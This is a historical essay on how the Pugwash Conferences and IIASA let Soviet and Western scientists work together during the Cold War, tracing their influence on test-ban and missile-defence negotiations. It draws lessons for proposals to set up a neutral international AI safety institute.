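# Cold War meeting places for Soviet and Western scientists, and proposals for a neutral AI safety institute

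## Why rival governments let their scientists meet

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together through a handful of international institutions, two of which still exist. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs began in 1957 as private meetings about nuclear weapons. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), founded in 1972, is a research centre near Vienna. Both served as neutral venues, which rival states accept because none of them is in control. The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence, and some researchers want a neutral venue for work on its dangers. Their proposals raise the old question of whether an institution that belongs to neither side can let scientists from hostile powers work on a danger they share.

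### The Manifesto and the Pugwash conferences

After the Second World War, Europe split into two blocs. The United States led one, whose military alliance was NATO, and the Soviet Union led the other, which formed the Warsaw Pact in 1955. The Americans had nuclear weapons from 1945 and the Soviets from 1949, and within a few years both were testing the far more destructive hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to travel to the West, so physicists from the two blocs could meet regularly only if Moscow at least tolerated it.

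Pugwash grew out of a public appeal. On 23 December 1954 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", on what a nuclear war would do. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Russell thought the next step should be an authoritative statement of scientific opinion. He wrote one, Albert Einstein signed it shortly before dying, and nine others added their names. Russell presented it in London on 9 July 1955, and it became known as *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955).

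Its signatories argued that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was now possible. Its radioactive dust would drift far beyond the target, so a war with many such bombs might end the human race. They thought a treaty against the bombs would not remove the danger, because both sides would start building them again as soon as war broke out. Governments therefore had to give up war itself. The signatories still wanted a treaty as a first step, since it would reduce the fear of sudden attack, but only "if each side believed that the other had carried it out sincerely". Arms control specialists later built the field of verification on that condition, which covers technical ways to check that another party is keeping a commitment.

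The signatories also reported that experts' views of the danger depended only on how much they knew, not on their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". If this is right, scientists from opposite camps can agree on facts while their governments quarrel. The Manifesto's eleven signatories are modest evidence for this. They agreed about what the bombs would do but differed about what governments should give up in response. None of them worked in the Soviet Union; the nearest was Leopold Infeld, a physicist in Warsaw. Three footnotes record their disagreements. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and a Communist, wanted the signatories to reject war "as a means of settling differences between States", a wording that leaves out civil wars and revolutions. He also wanted any limits on national sovereignty to have everyone's consent. The American geneticist Hermann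 Muller would accept disarmament only if it was balanced.

The conference the signatories had called for met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, Canada. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, in *British Pugwash Group*, counts 22 participants, including seven Americans, three Soviets, three Japanese and one scientist from China. Later conferences drew 150 to 250 people and moved from country to country; Pugwash held its 63rd in Hiroshima in November 2025. Canada belonged to NATO, so Pugwash's neutrality came from its rules rather than its first venue. It has no formal membership, and participants attend as individuals whose words do not bind a government or an employer. Pugwash has never run a laboratory. In 1995 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had signed the Manifesto.

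Governments as well as scientists benefit when scientists attend in a personal capacity. A government can hear how a rival's experts react to an idea without having proposed it, and can disown the idea if the reaction is bad. Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts from rival countries Track II dialogue, or Track 1.5 if officials also attend unofficially. In *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, the historians Kraft and Sachse (2019) treat Pugwash as a forum for Track II diplomacy, but stress how hard its scientists found it to reach across the blocs.

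### Bridge-building and IIASA

IIASA began within the US government. In May 1964 President Lyndon Johnson promised in a speech to "build bridges" to Eastern Europe through trade, ideas, visitors and humanitarian aid. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 304* (1964), his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, gave the State Department about two months to turn the promise into programmes. State Department officials wrote in a secret mid-1965 document, *Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, that Eastern Europe was already loosening its ties to Moscow and liberalising a little, and that the bridges were meant to keep this going. The ultimate objective included "the final dismantling of the Iron Curtain", the closed border between the blocs. Scientific contact was one item on a long list that also included consulates, shipping, tourist visas and feature films.

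The idea of a joint institute appeared the next year and changed within months. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald 1998) traces it through the White House files. In April 1966 a presidential memorandum, mostly about nuclear planning, restated the bridge-building policy and directed a group of officials to look for specific projects. The group's many suggestions in June included an East-West foundation or university that would give Eastern Europeans "Western instruction" in subjects such as farming and business administration. By November Francis Bator, a deputy national security adviser, was instead describing to Johnson an institution that would work on problems shared by all advanced economies, capitalist or communist, such as running factories, hospitals and air traffic or dealing with polluted water. Johnson approved, and asked Bundy, who had left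 to run the Ford Foundation, to sound out other governments. Moscow seems unlikely to have paid to be taught by the West, as the June proposal envisaged, but it could join Bator's institution as an equal.

The original motive persisted after it disappeared from the documents. Bundy toured European capitals in 1967 and circulated a report that, McDonald notes, never mentioned bridge-building and based its case on the merits of joint research. When the institute was founded in 1972, American officials admitted privately to the *New York Times* that they hoped such bridges would eventually liberalise the communist systems. In *Managing Systemic Convergence*, Riska-Campbell likewise traces the policy to national security calculations.

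The American government hoped the institute would help to change the Soviet Union. Rindzevičiūtė, who worked in the Moscow archives, thinks Soviet leaders understood this strategy rather well and tried to turn it to their own advantage (*The Power of Systems*, 2016). They wanted better methods for planning a large economy, which they believed American managers had. They also wanted computers. Western governments restricted the sale of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc because the machines were dual-use, meaning they had both civilian and military uses. Dzhermen Gvishiani, the chief Soviet negotiator and son-in-law of the Soviet premier, later wrote that he had hoped the institute would give Soviet scholars access to this technology. He also recalled that new technology was easier to get from abroad than from the Soviet Union's own military industries, which kept theirs secret.

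The two governments wanted the same institute for opposed reasons. Some in Washington expected American methods of analysis to change the Soviet system from within, while Moscow expected the same methods to make that system work better. Rindzevičiūtė explains their cooperation using an idea from the social psychologist Karl Weick, who observed that parties can cooperate without common values as long as they pursue similar goals and find each other predictable. On this account, the Americans and Soviets only had to agree on the researchers' day-to-day work, without settling whose expectation was right.

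McDonald, who wrote his history while on IIASA's staff, doubts that anyone would have founded the institute for East-West understanding alone, without the promise of first-class research. He thinks that research alone probably wouldn't have been enough either. Political backing counted most at the start and scientific promise at the end. He warns that he had far more American documents than others, but Rindzevičiūtė's Russian sources fit his account. On both sides, self-interest explains much of what might be credited to goodwill.

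Systems analysis was the subject that met both sets of wishes. It uses mathematical models to study large problems that cross disciplines and borders. An analyst of energy supply, for instance, writes equations that link fuel, power stations, prices and demand, then changes one assumption, such as the price of oil, to see how the rest responds. The field grew out of wartime work in mathematics and electronics, and much of its prestige came from RAND, an American research organisation that advised the US military. In 1967 RAND drew up a plan for the East-West institute at Bundy's request, and its analysts assured him that such techniques were "relatively independent of social structures and national values". But according to Rindzevičiūtė, the Americans may have been willing to share the techniques partly because they did not really think them neutral, and saw in them the habits of a market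 economy.

After six years of negotiation, representatives of twelve countries signed the institute's charter in London in October 1972. The Austrian government provided a former Habsburg palace in Laxenburg, about 15 kilometres from Vienna, which IIASA still occupies. Austria belonged to neither alliance, so IIASA's location, unlike that of Pugwash, was part of its neutrality. The institute's researchers worked on energy, food, water and the environment, and handled no classified data. The founders had agreed early on to avoid military strategy.

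IIASA is also formally nongovernmental. Its members, known as national member organisations, were academies and committees, one for each country, rather than governments joined by a treaty. This legal form suited both sides, and it spared the American and West German governments from signing alongside East Germany, a state they did not recognise. But governments still supplied most of the money, and the Soviet member answered to the state. Bundy wrote that the Soviets had almost certainly taken a governmental decision but wished to go ahead in "what they choose to call a 'nongovernmental' way".

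Scientists at Pugwash discussed the most dangerous technology of their time but did no joint laboratory work on it, while those at IIASA did years of joint research on other subjects. An AI safety institute would have to do joint research on the dangerous technology itself, and neither Pugwash nor IIASA offers a precedent for that.

### Why the question has returned

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. Private companies, most of them in the United States and China, usually hold them. Some of the risks cross borders, because software is easy to copy and a model that helps someone attack computer networks or design a pathogen endangers people who had no say in its release. AI safety research is the technical work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.

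In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels explicitly compares the present with 1955. He reports that leading Chinese and Western AI scientists agreed on a statement in Venice in 2024. They warned that misuse of advanced AI, or loss of control over it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to control such systems does not yet exist. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, so he is not a neutral source, but the list of participants supports his comparison because several of them, like the signatories of 1955, had helped create the field they were warning about. Pugwash has also taken up the subject, recently holding a meeting in Beijing on nuclear risk and disruptive technologies. British Pugwash's *Latest publications, events and news* includes a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons that an assembly of Nobel laureates adopted in July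 2026.

Unlike nuclear weapons, most frontier AI models are owned by companies rather than governments. A scientist who speaks in a personal capacity about nuclear weapons needs some freedom from a government. A scientist at an AI company also needs it from an employer, whose competitors may have scientists at the same meeting.

Proposals for a neutral AI institute often conflate three activities with very different requirements. An institution may host talks, as Pugwash does. This requires invitations, visas and a rule about who may quote whom, and each participant decides what to reveal. An institution may also assess evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Its authors read the published research and agree on a report about what is known, but run no experiments for it. Or an institution may carry out research, as IIASA does, with salaried staff who share data, computers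 and unfinished ideas for months or years. A government must then accept that its scientists will teach the other side as well as learn from it.

An institution can review research without conducting it. In the 1970s, IIASA's founders disagreed about computer models of the whole world economy and its resources. McDonald relates that they settled on a series of conferences where modellers presented their work and critics examined it, while IIASA itself did no global modelling. People who would have refused to sponsor the work were willing to have it reviewed.

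The Venice scientists asked for all three. They wanted an international body where national AI safety authorities could talk, and which would eventually audit regulations and set standards, a supervisory role that goes beyond assessing evidence. They also wanted independent funds for research on safety and verification, growing in time to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. That money could go to laboratories in different countries without Chinese and American researchers ever working in the same place. Verification is harder to divide this way, because a government has little reason to trust a checking device that its rival designed and tested alone. The scientists wanted international teams to develop verification methods and try to break them. The methods that Gardels lists from the statement include independent audits, tamper-resistant software records and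 mechanisms built into AI chips.

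## How the Pugwash conferences were run

Pugwash's organisers took about ten years to settle how its talks should work. The main source is Joseph Rotblat, who ran the organisation from 1959 to 1973. When he wrote *Fifty Pugwash Conferences* (Rotblat, 2000), he was the only person who had attended all fifty. He was also a founder of Pugwash and had reason to defend it, so it helps that historians have since checked parts of the story in Soviet and Chinese archives.

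### The first conference, July 1957

Bertrand Russell first planned to hold the conference in New Delhi, as a guest of the Indian government. The invitations had already gone out when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising began in late 1956, and he cancelled the meeting. He then needed someone else to pay. According to Rotblat's *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* (1998), Russell turned down the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis, who had suggested Monaco or his own yacht. The organisers went instead to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist in Ohio who, within days of the Manifesto, had offered to pay. According to McMaster University's *There are many advantages in holding the meeting in Canada*, his one condition was that they meet in Pugwash, where he was born.

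Eaton flew the foreign scientists from Montreal in his own plane and entertained them at his lodge by the sea. They held their sessions in the village's Masonic Temple. The agenda covered the hazards of nuclear energy, its international control and the responsibility of scientists. Rotblat had drawn up the agenda two years earlier with Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

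The organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, attributed its success mainly to the participants being scientists of international repute, trained to judge a problem on the facts. About 70 per cent of them were physicists. They knew one another's work and trusted one another's honesty about evidence, even if they trusted little else. The discussion of radioactive fallout supports his view. Soviet and Western scientists seemed at first to disagree about how dangerous it was, then realised that they had approached the question differently, and soon agreed on a report. They made less progress on the control of nuclear weapons, producing only a list of topics for later meetings.

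Alexander Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet group, described a rougher meeting in his report to his superiors in Moscow. The report, which the historian Fabian Lüscher found and writes about in the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, mentions fierce political disagreements, especially between the Americans and the Soviets. The two accounts of the meeting are compatible if the participants agreed about physics and argued about policy.

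### Invitations, privacy and working groups

Before leaving, the participants appointed a Continuing Committee of five to organise further conferences. Its members were Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States, and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. They met in London that December and argued for two days about whom the conferences were for. Russell wanted large assemblies that would address resolutions to the world. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist whom they had invited, wanted small meetings on urgent political problems, aimed at governments. Rabinowitch preferred something in between, where scientists could work out their own views on the social effects of science.

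The organisers decided to hold mass meetings only rarely and alternated between two smaller kinds of meeting, often holding two conferences a year. From 1967 they held one large conference a year, along with symposia of 25 to 30 people, few enough to sit round one table. Russell took his public campaigning to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, while Rotblat resigned from its executive to concentrate on Pugwash.

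The committee chose the place, the programme and every participant, often on a colleague's recommendation. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, conclude that its leaders carefully engineered the informality for which Pugwash was known. They had good reason to, because in 1950s America anyone who discussed peace with Soviet scientists risked being called a communist or a dupe. The organisers therefore looked for Western participants from both left and right, including some with friends in government. In 1957 they listed Eric Burhop, a strongly left-wing physicist based in Britain, as a member of staff rather than a participant. By the early 1960s the committee regarded even Russell and Szilard as troublesome, and both took part less.

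Scientists attended in a personal capacity so that they would not have to defend an official position. Newspaper quotes would have largely defeated this purpose, so the committee kept journalists out of the working discussions and applied what is now called the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may reveal who said what. Rotblat argued that privacy was needed because new ideas often sound half-baked, and people keep them to themselves when the press is in the room.

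A conference lasted three to five days. Participants received one another's papers in advance and spent the sessions discussing them. The organisers booked good hotels, set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations, and arranged concerts, picnics and walks on the beach. As the conferences grew beyond a hundred people, real discussion became harder, and from 1961 the participants regularly split into working groups on particular subjects. In a newsletter, Pugwash (1979) hoped that better background papers would make the next conference's groups more focused than some recent ones had been.

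Pugwash made public much less than participants had said. After each annual conference the committee, later renamed the Council, issued a summary with recommendations, and nobody else could speak for Pugwash. Participants in the symposia did not have to agree on anything. Most of these practices survive. The charter that Pugwash (2026) adopted in April keeps the rules on personal capacity and membership, and the programme that Pugwash (2025) drew up for Hiroshima mixed open sessions, closed sessions and parallel working groups.

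Many people came back to Pugwash, although an invitation one year did not entitle anyone to another. Canadian Pugwash Group's *Forums and Conferences* puts total attendance up to 1997 at about 10,000, by a little over 3,000 people, an average of roughly three meetings each. Repeated attendance gave people time to learn whose word they could rely on. In 1960 Topchiev formally asked the committee to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat thought the congress was a propaganda exercise that would discredit Pugwash in the West, and he defeated the proposal. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him.

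### Money and national groups

Eaton paid for three of the first five conferences. For two years he left the scientists alone, but in 1959 he insisted on changes to the wording of a conference's public statement. He had also befriended the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who received a prize steer from him and sent him three horses. The committee's American members feared that people would take Eaton's opinions for those of Pugwash. They said publicly that they could no longer accept his support, and the committee stopped asking for it. The Americans also wanted to drop the name Pugwash, and proposed "P-COSWA", with a silent P, as a compromise.

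The committee asked scientists in each country to form a national group. There were ten groups by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. Each sent in a report and paid an agreed sum every year, and these payments made Pugwash less dependent on any one patron. Money remained short in the United States, where foundations were wary of being associated with Pugwash.

The national groups brought people into Pugwash who knew their own governments. They also let smaller countries raise matters that interested the superpowers less. European members formed their own group in 1959. Kraft's *Confronting the German Problem* shows how East and West German scientists began a dialogue within Pugwash in the early 1960s, when West Germany did not recognise the East German state.

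### How the Soviet and Western participants differed

The Soviet Communist Party's top leaders approved the 1957 Soviet delegation. It consisted of three scientists and an interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who reported to the KGB. The scientists were connected with the Academy of Sciences, which handled much of the country's scientific contact with the West. At the first session, Pavlichenko added party propaganda to his translation of Topchiev's speech. Rabinowitch, whose first language was Russian, told him bluntly that Topchiev had said no such thing and gave the correct version.

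Rotblat described the later Soviet participants differently on two occasions. In his 1998 lecture, he said that a few had obviously come to push the party line, but that most were genuine scientists and behaved as such. In a 1994 interview (Spencer, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*), he said that many were officials who more or less presented the government's view, or party members who followed it, and that only a few were really independent, including the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Igor Tamm, who said what they thought. Rotblat believed Moscow let these independent scientists come because the West would not have taken a delegation of party hacks seriously.

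The earlier version is probably closer to the truth, since it fits what the archives show about selection. But a scientist could follow the party line in public and still weigh an argument on its merits. Rotblat recalled a working group in 1973 that had agreed on a statement. Its convenor, Vasily Emelyanov, a senior Soviet nuclear official, had signed it, but a KGB man arrived late and more or less forced him to withdraw his name. Rotblat thought the Soviet authorities worried less about discussion than about a document that openly contradicted their policy. If so, the privacy of the meetings mattered more to the Soviet participants than to the Western ones.

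Western participants could criticise their governments freely but had more trouble getting them to listen. According to History News Network, British officials were deeply suspicious of Pugwash and Rotblat in the late 1950s. Around the time of the 1960 Moscow conference, the American and British governments came to see the conferences as a useful channel, and people close to government, such as Henry Kissinger and the British scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman, began to attend. Officials then tried to influence the guest list, and a British diplomat complained that Rotblat would not "pay any attention to what we think".

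This difference affected how ideas from the conferences reached governments. Communist governments briefed their scientists before a conference and questioned them afterwards, so whatever a Soviet participant heard could reach the leadership quickly. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this a paradox of state strength, because scientists in a dictatorship had less freedom to dissent, but those the state trusted had better access to power. Western scientists relied on their own contacts or on colleagues who advised ministers.

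Access did not ensure that the leadership would take the ideas seriously. In the weeks after the first conference, the Soviet leadership mostly used it for publicity. It ordered press coverage, and the authorities collected signatures from 198 scientists for a statement supporting the latest Soviet proposal on nuclear tests. At one conference in the 1960s, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist with high political office, defended the Soviet policy of building missile defences. At the next, he again asked for detailed objections to it. Rotblat concluded that Millionshchikov was collecting arguments to use against his own generals: "In Russia he took our position. In our meeting, he took their position!"

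### China's long absence

The Chinese government controlled its participants at least as closely. When Russell asked the geologist Li Siguang to sign the Manifesto, foreign ministry officials held meetings about it and drafted replies in Li's name, but never sent one. China did send the theoretical physicist Zhou Peiyuan to the first conference. *Minding the Gap* (Barrett, 2020) reports that he attended four between 1957 and 1960, and that official attitudes in Beijing then ranged from ambivalence to open hostility for twenty-five years. Barrett found in *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences* that senior party officials helped choose the participants, shape their message and set their aims, which included winning over sympathetic foreigners and showing solidarity with the Soviet Union.

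The second aim disappeared when China and the Soviet Union fell out around 1960. Chinese officials had also come to believe that the Americans had taken over the conferences. The make-up of the Continuing Committee probably did not help. From 1958 to 1962 it had three members each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, which were the only nuclear powers when the arrangement began. When the committee broadened its membership in 1962, it set aside a seat for India or Japan, but none for China.

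Western scientists kept trying to bring the Chinese back. Barrett's chapter in Kraft and Sachse describes the efforts of the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, who had friends in China and whose husband worked for the president of Ghana. In 1965 she and some American colleagues planned a meeting in Ghana, which the Ghanaian academy of sciences would host without using the name Pugwash. A coup in February 1966 ended the plan.

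Barrett doubts that Beijing would have accepted anyway. China had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, and the Americans wanted to discuss it. The Chinese government said the bomb was meant to break the nuclear powers' monopoly, and that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would preserve that monopoly. The Western participants' opposition to their own governments' nuclear policies made little difference to officials who thought this way.

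Pugwash kept inviting Chinese scientists for years. Hodgkin, who became its president in 1975, wrote to Zhou personally about the 1977 conference. Zhou answered that he was too busy repairing the damage of the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political upheaval in which he had come under attack. Chinese scientists returned only in the mid-1980s, after Deng Xiaoping had come to power and opened the country to much more scientific exchange.

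Pugwash's rules protected what participants said in the room, but they could not satisfy a government that objected to who had set the agenda and to what a successful discussion would mean for its own weapons. A government that thinks a forum belongs to the other powers may stay away however courteous the invitations are. In China's case, the friendships meant there was still someone to write to, but the answer changed because of politics in Beijing.

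### What a conference could not do

By 1998 Pugwash had four offices and was holding eight to ten small meetings a year, but it had no laboratory, permanent research staff or common store of data. Its participants could settle a question quickly if one of them already knew the relevant facts, as they did with fallout in 1957, but when the answer depended on a new experiment, they could only recommend that someone do it.

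They also had to rely on whatever figures their own governments gave them. Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, attended Pugwash meetings and wrote in his memoirs about his exchanges with Americans at conferences. According to Spencer's summary, Arbatov sometimes denied what the Americans told him because his own side had given him different information, and later found that the American numbers were generally right.

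## What Pugwash contributed to arms control

People who attended Pugwash often credited it with treaties. In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, drafted a report for the Academy of Sciences on the movement's first fifteen years. Evangelista (2023) quotes it from the Academy's archive in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he thought came from Pugwash proposals, including the treaties on nuclear tests (1963), the spread of nuclear weapons (1968) and missile defences (1972). He was writing for the institution that sent him to the meetings, so he had reason to make them sound useful.

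The organisers wrote in the Pugwash Newsletter (1964) that they had "little doubt" their discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal at the United Nations. They also pointed out how closely ideas at the official talks in Geneva matched their own. This similarity is weak evidence of influence, because the diplomats and the scientists may have been reading the same books. For nuclear tests and missile defences, though, enough records survive to trace an idea from a conversation towards a government's decision.

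### The test ban and the black boxes

From 1958 the American, Soviet and British governments negotiated over a ban on nuclear tests. They could detect most tests in the air from a distance, partly because the wind carried radioactive dust across borders. A deep underground test usually left only a tremor. In principle a seismologist can tell an explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion first pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. But if the event is small or the instrument is far away, background noise often hides that first movement.

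*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), the main history of the negotiations, shows how much the ability to identify tremors depended on where the instruments stood. In 1960 Richard Latter, an analyst at RAND, calculated that a network with 21 posts in the Soviet Union would leave about 53 unidentifiable tremors there each year. Adding four posts, placed mainly in earthquake zones, would reduce the number to 20. A government could also cheat by muffling its explosions in a large cavity, which by one American estimate could weaken the signal by a factor of 200 or more. The physicist Hans Bethe thought that detecting even a fairly large muffled test might take 600 posts in the Soviet Union.

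Western governments therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. It had offered to accept three visits a year, but withdrew the offer in November 1961, when the Americans were still asking for at least twelve.

Seismologists had already tried to narrow the gap through official channels. In May 1960 American, Soviet and British experts met in Geneva to compare research programmes on detecting underground tests. The Americans changed parts of theirs in response to Soviet criticism, and Yuri Riznichenko presented a substantial Soviet programme. Then a summit in Paris collapsed over an American spy plane that the Soviets had shot down. On 27 May the Soviet diplomat in Geneva announced that his country saw no need for research on its own territory, visibly embarrassing his own scientists. The experts had already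 disagreed, especially about muffling, on which the Soviets refused to experiment, so the summit's collapse may only have ended a plan that was already in trouble.

Riznichenko returned to the problem at the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962. With the Soviet physicists Lev Artsimovich and Igor Tamm and the Americans David Inglis, Richard Leghorn and Alexander Rich, he published a signed statement in favour of sealed, automatic seismic stations, which soon became known as "black boxes". According to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, the unmanned stations would stand in the main earthquake zones, and an international body or the other side would have some control over the equipment and data. Foreigners would not have to live at the stations, and better records would leave fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests. The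 six scientists concluded that an international commission would then need very few inspections. This was a careful compromise, since it implied that some would still be necessary.

The proposal reached all three governments within weeks. Hansard (1962), the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that in November the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that it came from scientists at Pugwash. He also listed its weaknesses: the system would need a great many instruments, people would have to service and replace them, and someone might tamper with them. American diplomats raised the idea privately with the Soviets, and on 3 December the Soviet delegation in Geneva formally proposed it. A week later the Soviets named three sites and agreed that foreigners could help to deliver and replace the boxes. But they left out the other half of the compromise, inspections,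 arguing that the boxes made them unnecessary. A British minister replied (Hansard, 19 December) that no unmanned station could identify every tremor.

### Three inspections or eight

Nikita Khrushchev gave way on this point on 19 December, when he wrote to President Kennedy and offered two or three inspections a year. Kennedy was delighted that the Soviets had accepted the principle of inspections, but puzzled by Khrushchev's belief that the Americans had already suggested two to four. In his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy insisted that the only number the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had mentioned was eight to ten. Dean's account, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, supports this. He recalled that the Soviet deputy foreign minister had read out a figure of two or three from a memorandum by Khrushchev.

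The misunderstanding came partly through Pugwash. Some American scientists at the London conference had said privately that they thought the West would accept very few inspections. In late October Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, met the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov, whom he knew from earlier Pugwash meetings. Wiesner told him that if Moscow accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably reduce its demand. Jacobson and Stein believe Wiesner only wanted to restart the talks and did not mean three or four. According to Norman Cousins, an American editor who visited him in 1963, Khrushchev said he had taken the reports of these conversations as an American commitment and had therefore persuaded his ministers to approve three inspections. Khrushchev may have exaggerated how far the Americans had misled him, but American officials conceded that the misunderstanding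 might be honest.

Fedorov had no way to be sure whether Wiesner was speaking for himself or for the president. When Soviet diplomats quoted the conversation in Geneva the next year, the Americans could not deny it, which damaged their case with the neutral countries on the committee.

American and Soviet officials, later joined by British officials, met ten times in January 1963. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on these talks shows that they exchanged a good deal of technical information, including a Soviet list of 73 seismic stations and measurements of background noise at possible sites for the boxes. Kennedy had objected that the three Soviet sites lay outside the worst earthquake zones, where they would help detect tremors but not identify them. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the sites. The Americans lowered their request from ten boxes to seven, while the Soviets stayed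 at three.

The two sides were no closer on inspections. The Americans cut their demand to seven in February, and Wiesner thought five would be enough. The chief American negotiator, William Foster, said three would be too few because a country would have to hold back one or two visits to deter cheating late in the year, leaving only one for most of the year. The Americans would not settle on a number until they knew how an inspection would work, which the Soviets refused to discuss until the Americans accepted their number.

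Even if the two sides had agreed on a number, the US Senate might have rejected the treaty. In May a senator's staff counted at most 57 votes for the American proposal, ten short of the two-thirds it needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed forces, thought that seven inspections would not deter Soviet cheating. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a complete ban with any number of inspections. Also in May, 34 senators backed a simpler ban on tests in the air and the oceans, which the United States could monitor without entering Soviet territory. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in June. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

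The black boxes therefore helped to restart negotiations on a treaty that nobody signed. The treaty that governments did sign in 1963 left out underground tests, which the boxes were meant to detect. Pugwash may still have helped by keeping a test ban under discussion and by teaching scientists on each side what the other could accept. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Kennedy used Cousins, rather than a scientific conference, to tell Khrushchev that he really wanted a treaty. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, finds that American negotiators were mainly concerned with world opinion, their allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons. Millionshchikov gave Pugwash generous credit by putting the 1963 treaty on his list.

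### Missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) is an interceptor that destroys an incoming nuclear missile before it lands. Because ABMs do not threaten cities, most people found the case against them strange when they first heard it. Suppose a government believes it can deter an attack only if 100 of its warheads would reach their targets. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of all incoming warheads, the government needs 200. It cannot be sure the defence will stop only half, so it will probably build more. The rival then has a reason to expand its defence. As long as a warhead costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, both countries spend more and neither is safer.

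Some American scientists added that defences would make a crisis more dangerous. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit, so each side would have a reason to strike first. The American government was less convinced. In March 1967 its ambassador to NATO, Harlan Cleveland, told the allies that neither side would be tempted to strike first, because no foreseeable defence could keep the damage to an acceptable level. Cleveland (1967) based his case against defences on the arms race and the cost. The United States had studied systems costing 4 to 40 billion dollars, and he expected a full Soviet system to cost at least 20 billion.

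American scientists had begun to put these arguments to Soviet colleagues in 1964. According to *Arms control physics* (von Hippel, 1989), they said a determined enemy could defeat any such defence, and they proposed a treaty to limit it. The best evidence that they changed anyone's mind concerns Millionshchikov. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Rani Martin, 2022) reviews this evidence in a case study that tests Evangelista's argument step by step. Sources differ on Millionshchikov's exact views, but he seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964. Two Americans who met him then found him much more sympathetic when they met him again later that year, and thought smaller, informal meetings in between had made the difference. Many of these exchanges took place in a Soviet-American study group on disarmament that had grown out of Pugwash. Martin thinks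 a few days a year at the conferences would not have been enough, but that the group could hardly have existed without them.

Soviet leaders were much harder to persuade. Cleveland told the NATO allies that Soviet officials and scholars had heard the Western argument for years, at Pugwash and elsewhere, and had understood it well enough to publish rebuttals. Premier Alexei Kosygin gave his own rebuttal on a visit to London in early 1967. He said he fully understood that defences could lead the other side to build more offensive weapons, according to a record of the talks published by the National Security Archive. But he thought that if every country perfected its defences, nuclear war would become impossible. The Americans seemed to him to prefer offensive weapons because they were cheaper. He asked what kind of philosophy was concerned with "killing people in the cheapest possible way",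 according to the British record of the exchange.

Kosygin had not changed his mind by June, when he met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to him why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. He said he was still shocked by McNamara's remark that offensive weapons cost less, according to notes by Benjamin Read, a State Department official, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. He also refused to discuss defences alone, as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit shows. His refusal may have been partly a bargaining position, since the Soviet ambassador had said in January that Moscow would talk if the agenda also covered offensive missiles.

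The formal talks began in 1969 and covered both. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, neither country could defend its whole territory. Each could protect its capital and one field of long-range missiles, and in 1974 they agreed to protect only one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### The dispute over influence

Evangelista makes the fullest case for Pugwash in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argues that American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists that missile defences should be limited, and that the Soviet scientists took this argument to their leaders, who agreed. The Soviet scientists could reach the leaders through the Academy and the government's arms control commission, and the leaders respected them. The Soviet government later used the Americans' reasoning in its statements. Evangelista also found moments when the leaders were clearly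 paying attention. In 1967, for example, political leaders heard that a scientist and a military official in the Soviet delegation had disagreed about missile defence at a Pugwash conference.

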